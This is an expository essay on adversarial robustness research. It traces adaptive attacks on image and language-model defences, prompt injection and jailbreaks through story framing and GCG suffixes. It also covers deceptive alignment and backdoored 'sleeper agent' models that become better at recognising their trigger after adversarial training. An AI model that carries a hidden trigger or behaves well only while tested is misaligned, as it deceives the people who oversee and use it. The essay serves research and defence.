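Real attackers can often make many attempts, because they can practise on their own copy of an agent before sending anything to a victim. In the AgentDojo tests by Chen and colleagues, the median successful attack took 29 tries and cost $1.44 against GPT-5.5, compared with 96 tries and $13.20 against the Qwen model trained with SecPO.

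## What the image record teaches about testing and about alignment

Many robustness defences did well in their developers' own tests and badly in later ones. Examples include detectors and purifiers for images, and R2D2 for text. Image researchers responded with a rule that nobody should trust a defence until it has faced adaptive attacks. Some researchers also see a decade of trouble with image classifiers as a warning about aligning AI systems in general. There is far more evidence for the rule about testing than for the warning about alignment.

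### Why a defence needs its own attacks

Ready-made attacks exploit the weaknesses of earlier models. A new defence can block such an attack, for example by hiding the gradient, without fixing the weaknesses. The problem gets worse if a team tries ten versions of a defence against one fixed attack and publishes the one with the best score, because that score partly reflects which version happened to suit that attack.

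By 2020 most researchers accepted that a defence should be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by the time they wrote. They then re-tested thirteen image defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Developers had already run adaptive attacks on almost all of them, yet all thirteen were substantially less accurate under attack than their developers had claimed. Most of the defended networks did no better under attack than a baseline without the defence.

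The team picked the thirteen defences for variety, so their result isn't a failure rate for all published defences. But they reported on every one they picked, whatever the outcome. They also contacted all the developers beforehand. One group didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

The original tests mostly failed because developers did not adapt their attacks well enough to the new defences. They often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without asking what the new defence changed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. They also tested the common claim that a defence works best when combined with adversarial training. Many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against an attack too weak to find its mistakes.

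No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and the team concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing. A standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack is therefore only a minimum test, and a defence that passes it may still fail against an attack designed for that defence.

The same pattern has since appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve language-model defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

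Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who worked on both re-tests, showed how basic the mistakes can be in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He took a defence that a top security conference had published that year. Its network classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Under the developers' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures they tested, a clear sign that the attack was not working. Carlini changed one character in the test code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

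### Two pessimistic papers from 2025

Carlini said in the same talk that he can check an image defence in two days, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to check a defence for a language model. Two position papers from early 2025 develop this worry. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress, and Schwinn and colleagues fear that researchers will repeat the cycle of flawed defences and later corrections, with more at stake. Both papers start from the differences between images and text that make Madry's formula hard to apply, and both also give reasons that concern how researchers work.

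The most important models are commercial products that change without notice. A company can respond to a newly published attack by updating its model, and outsiders then can't tell whether the model has become more robust or merely has a filter for that one attack. They also can't repeat the original experiment, because the old version is no longer available.

Robustness scores also reflect things other than robustness. HarmBench, for example, counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so the models do it when asked plainly. Schwinn and colleagues point out that such a model gets a worse robustness score because of a design choice, even though no attack has changed its behaviour. Rando and colleagues describe a similar problem with judges. If a defence blocks every reply that a certain language model classifies as harmful, and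 the tester uses the same model as the judge, the defence will get a perfect score even if it lets harmful replies through.

Image researchers can also check a test by letting the attacker change the picture without limit. The attacker can then replace it with a different picture, so accuracy should fall to almost nothing. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. The weak tests of LLaVA fail this check, because they left the model more than 50% accurate even when the attacker could change everything. According to Schwinn and colleagues, the check doesn't work for chatbots, because automated attacks on them often fail even with no limit on the prompt. A failed attack on a chatbot is therefore little help in judging whether the test was sound.

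Finally, they expected few independent re-tests. Outside researchers had broken more than 50 published defences for image models, but attacks on language models take so much computation and manual work that many groups would lack the means or the incentive to re-test defences there.

### What the two papers propose

Rando and colleagues ask researchers to say whether a paper aims to find vulnerabilities in real systems or to understand robustness scientifically. They accept a vague notion of harm for the first purpose if the danger is clear, but they think the second requires narrow, formal problems, such as resisting pixel changes of up to 8/255. If researchers can't make progress on those, they argue, there is little hope for vaguer problems.

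Schwinn and colleagues suggest benchmarks that test one narrow behaviour, such as whether a model uses slurs when told to, because a program can detect this far more reliably than harm in general. Developers could also train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a certain hidden phrase. Testers could clearly tell whether an attack had obtained the key, and since they would know that a successful input exists, any failure would show that the search had missed it. That would restore something like the missing check. Schwinn and colleagues also want public leaderboards, more work on open models, and access to fixed versions of commercial models for a guaranteed period.

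The most serious objection the two papers discuss is that narrow problems may teach researchers little about real attacks. Image researchers spent years on small pixel changes, and networks that withstood them still failed in fog or after a change of colour. Schwinn and colleagues accept this and present narrow problems as a complement to work on whole systems. But the image record supports the objection more than they acknowledge, since the best-defined problem in the field remains unsolved after thousands of papers.

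Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks. An image classifier must output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that someone can assemble a harmful answer from harmless-looking parts. That is a fair objection, though the simpler goal does seem to help. Schwinn and colleagues note that classifiers that screen prompts and replies have given strong results, and that image researchers had nothing comparable because an image classifier's output is only a label.

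Rando and colleagues grant that models may already be getting better at resisting typical attacks, but they see little improvement in the worst case and worry that poor tests hide this. They think layers of filters and secrecy protect users but also keep outsiders from measuring how well the system works.

### How the predictions have held up

Schwinn and colleagues promised to review their own arguments a year or more after publication and invited critics to take part. As of October 2026, they do not seem to have published that review. Two later papers that cite theirs support parts of their case. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that language-model judges do not reliably measure adversarial robustness. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) offers a shared toolbox for robustness research, much like the common frameworks Schwinn and colleagues had asked for.

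Their expectation about re-tests was partly wrong, because the re-test of twelve defences came out the same year. But researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write it, which fits the argument that such work needs resources many academic groups lack.

Both papers also described automated attacks as weak, a description that is becoming outdated. Schwinn and colleagues wrote that automated attacks typically succeed considerably less than 100% of the time, even against undefended models, but in the SecPO tests of October 2026, two automated searches succeeded against undefended models every time. Those tests measured prompt injection, a good example of the measurable problem both papers called for and an area where adversarial training has produced some of its clearest gains on text.

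### Fort's argument from vision to alignment

Stanislav Fort, a co-author of the study by Salvatore and colleagues, argued in 2024 that image robustness is a small version of the alignment problem. People recognise a tortoise without being able to state the rule they use, so developers can't program it and have to convey it through labelled examples. They teach a chatbot human values in much the same way. In both cases the trained model agrees with people on nearly every ordinary test.

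The agreement can be misleading when inputs have thousands of dimensions. Harmful perturbations are so rare that random testing almost never finds one, yet nearly every picture has some close by. An ordinary network can therefore do well on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and get every one wrong under attack. Fort expects general AI systems to have similar failures. He also thinks adversarial training can't remove them, because it corrects mistakes one at a time and there are far too many. He concludes that researchers should solve the problem in vision first, where the right answers are known and good benchmarks exist.

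The argument is convincing about testing, since a good average score is little evidence of good worst-case behavior in either field. It is less convincing as a claim that the two problems have the same form. People agree about which images show a tortoise, so there is a single rule to teach the model, but they often disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse. Fort also compares hidden failures in vision with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it is being tested. An image classifier doesn't pass tests for that reason, and the two cases are alike only in that ordinary tests would miss the problem.

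### Fort's defence and its re-test

Fort was also hopeful, partly because of a defence that he and Balaji Lakshminarayanan had just published in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). The defence gives the network copies of a picture at several resolutions, with random noise added to each. Small classifiers attached to different layers then score every class. The defence rescales these scores and takes the third-highest for each class, rather than the average, so that falsely high scores from one or two layers can't decide the result. The paper reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, close to the best result on RobustBench.

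Attacks on this network also tended to produce changes that people could interpret. If someone started from a blank picture and changed it until the network classified it as a cat, cat-like features appeared. Adversarially trained networks often behave this way, so the result looked like a sign that this network recognised cats by features that people also use.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-tested the defense on 100 images from each dataset, using a version trained with the published code. The table gives the resulting accuracies at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

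| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Plain gradient search with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Best adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

They also checked whether the original attack could find harmful perturbations that were known to exist. They replaced the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have one nearby, then ran the attack. It should have succeeded every time, but it succeeded in only 60% of these checks because the defence's randomness and its way of combining scores had hidden the gradient.

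The first version of the re-test, which reported accuracy near zero, contained a serious mistake of its own. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had broken the 8/255 limit. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and the limit applied to the change from the previous round's picture instead of from the original, so the total change could grow to 160/255, which anyone would notice. The testers acknowledged the error, and the table shows their corrected figures. They now recommend saving the attacked pictures and checking them with a separate program.

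Fort measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the defence, a result he calls preliminary. He also questions whether every successful attack is a failure of the network. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures, a house the network called a road and a sea it called a mountain, and most people chose the network's answer from a short list. If people also see a road, the change has altered the correct answer and isn't a perturbation in the usual sense. But two pictures are little evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

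The low scores weaken Fort's hope of quick progress in vision, but they don't refute his argument about alignment, which never depended on this defence. They also show that a network can seem to share human concepts when people inspect it and still fail under attack. Robust networks tend to have interpretable gradients, but networks that aren't robust can have them too.

### Carlini's advice to alignment researchers

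Carlini drew nearly the opposite practical conclusion in a talk to alignment researchers. He agreed that the problems are alike, since a chatbot that refuses a plain request but answers a disguised one looks safe only until someone tries to break it. But he advised them to avoid any problem that can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples. His field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on a task that any five-year-old can do. In 2020 the trend in robust accuracy had made him optimistic that it would reach about 90% within a few years, but it levelled off.

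He said there were many ways to choose a different problem but didn't list any. One possibility is to limit what a system can do instead of perfecting how it judges its inputs. An email assistant that has no permission to send messages can't leak anything by email, however clever the prompt injection is. A filter for harmful conversations doesn't avoid the problem, because it has adversarial examples of its own.

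Adam Gleave, another researcher, asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might. An image classifier can take a million continuous numbers as input, whereas a prompt might have a thousand words, each from a fixed vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. He worried that somebody could solve the problem for text and nobody could confirm it.

Vocabulary size may matter less than this suggests, because much of the apparent safety of text models so far has come from weak searches for attacks. Small classifiers for tasks such as spam detection did become very robust when attackers could add only a few tokens, which supports Carlini's guess for narrow tasks.

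### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues tried to explain why images have been so difficult, and their explanation gives Fort's comparison a mathematical form. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class *c* as the set of all pictures that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence:

$$\text{PM}(c) = \{x \in [0,1]^{D} : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

*D* is the number of values in a picture, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90% confident that it shows a cat. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy:

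$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the samples in one direction. If samples vary equally in three directions, *d* is 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, *d* is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation is in one direction.

For an ordinary network with no robustness, *d* is about 3,060 out of 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it is about 10 by one estimation method and about 20 by another. If each dimension allowed only two values, 20 dimensions would give about a million pictures and 3,060 would give about 10⁹²¹. Nearly all the pictures that the network classifies as cats with high confidence therefore look like noise to a person.

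This suggests a reason for adversarial examples. A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every point, so any picture of a dog is near an image that the network classifies as "cat". If this explanation is right, robust networks should have sets of lower dimension, and random pictures should lie further from those sets.

Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and both held. Dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks. The squared distance from a random picture to the set rose from near zero to about 600. For comparison, the squared distance between two random pictures is about 512. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, people could recognise a few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes as a horse, a dog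 or a deer. ImageNet networks showed similar trends.

### What the manifold study leaves open

The correlation across networks is clear, but some of it may come from how the study measured dimension. The sampling starts from noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a small change to the noise is enough to make a network confident, the samples stay almost as varied as the noise, and *d* stays near 3,072. The estimated dimension therefore partly measures distance, so the two predictions are not fully independent.

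The 90% threshold also affects ordinary and robust networks differently. Ordinary networks often classify real photographs with at least 95% confidence, while robust ones usually give 60% to 70% even when they are right. A robust network's set therefore contains only pictures it is unusually confident about, which may make the set look smaller. The comparison with people is rough as well, because it uses photographs from a dataset to represent everything a person would call a cat, including drawings.

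In contrast, the earlier *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) found that more accurate and more robust networks have sets of *higher* dimension. Fort and Surya Ganguli worked on both papers. The results may be compatible, because the 2022 study concerned robustness to damaged pictures rather than to attacks. It also estimated dimension differently, by checking how often random slices through the space of pictures meet the set. Still, lower dimension alone doesn't show that a network is better.

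The correlation also doesn't show that high dimension causes the weakness, because adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy separately. A direct test would be to train networks to have a lower dimension, without using attacks in training, and see whether robust accuracy rises.

Salvatore and colleagues hope that ideas for fixing adversarial examples will help with alignment in general, which goes further than any of their experiments. They warn that good behaviour over all possible images and texts may be even harder to achieve. They leave language to future work, but expect that many gibberish texts would lead a model to predict any given next word. They didn't measure a model's values or intentions. They call networks "exponentially misaligned" in the sense that most of the images a network confidently assigns to a class are ones people wouldn't put there.

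### Misreading a picture and complying with a request

A classifier that labels a cat "guacamole" has misidentified what is in the picture. When someone gets a chatbot to answer a dangerous question by placing it in a story, the model has usually interpreted the question correctly, since it could hardly give a detailed answer otherwise. The failure is in how the model responds to the question.

Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of such failures in 2023, which *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises. Only one resembles an image classifier's mistake. In mismatched generalisation, a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover, so part of the model can handle a request that the part responsible for refusals fails to recognise. This is fairly close to an image classifier being given a picture unlike its training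 data. In competing objectives, being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, and an attacker makes helpfulness prevail. An image classifier has only one objective, so it has no equivalent conflict.

The gibberish suffixes that GCG produces seem closer to image attacks, because they mean nothing to people. They likely disrupt the model's decision to refuse without impairing its understanding of the request. Image research is probably most useful here, because deciding whether to refuse is a kind of classification. Rando and colleagues make this connection in discussing methods that look for signs of harmful behaviour in a model's activations. Image detectors used similar methods, and better attacks defeated them.

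Prompt injection fits the image analogy less well. An agent may read both its user's request and the injected instruction correctly and still follow the injected one. Training it to read more reliably wouldn't teach it whose instructions to follow, so SecPO trains for that directly.

Carlini argued that attacks are worth studying even where nobody is attacking, because if a determined adversary can't make a model deceive its user, the model won't do so by chance. The argument holds only if the adversary can produce every situation the model might encounter. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 would pass any such test today, because nobody knows those factors.

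A model can also be both robust and misaligned. Robustness training keeps a model's answers steady, but people have to specify which answers are right. If a model has learned a harmful goal, making its behaviour more stable could make the goal harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training had a similar effect on backdoored models, teaching them to recognise their trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor.
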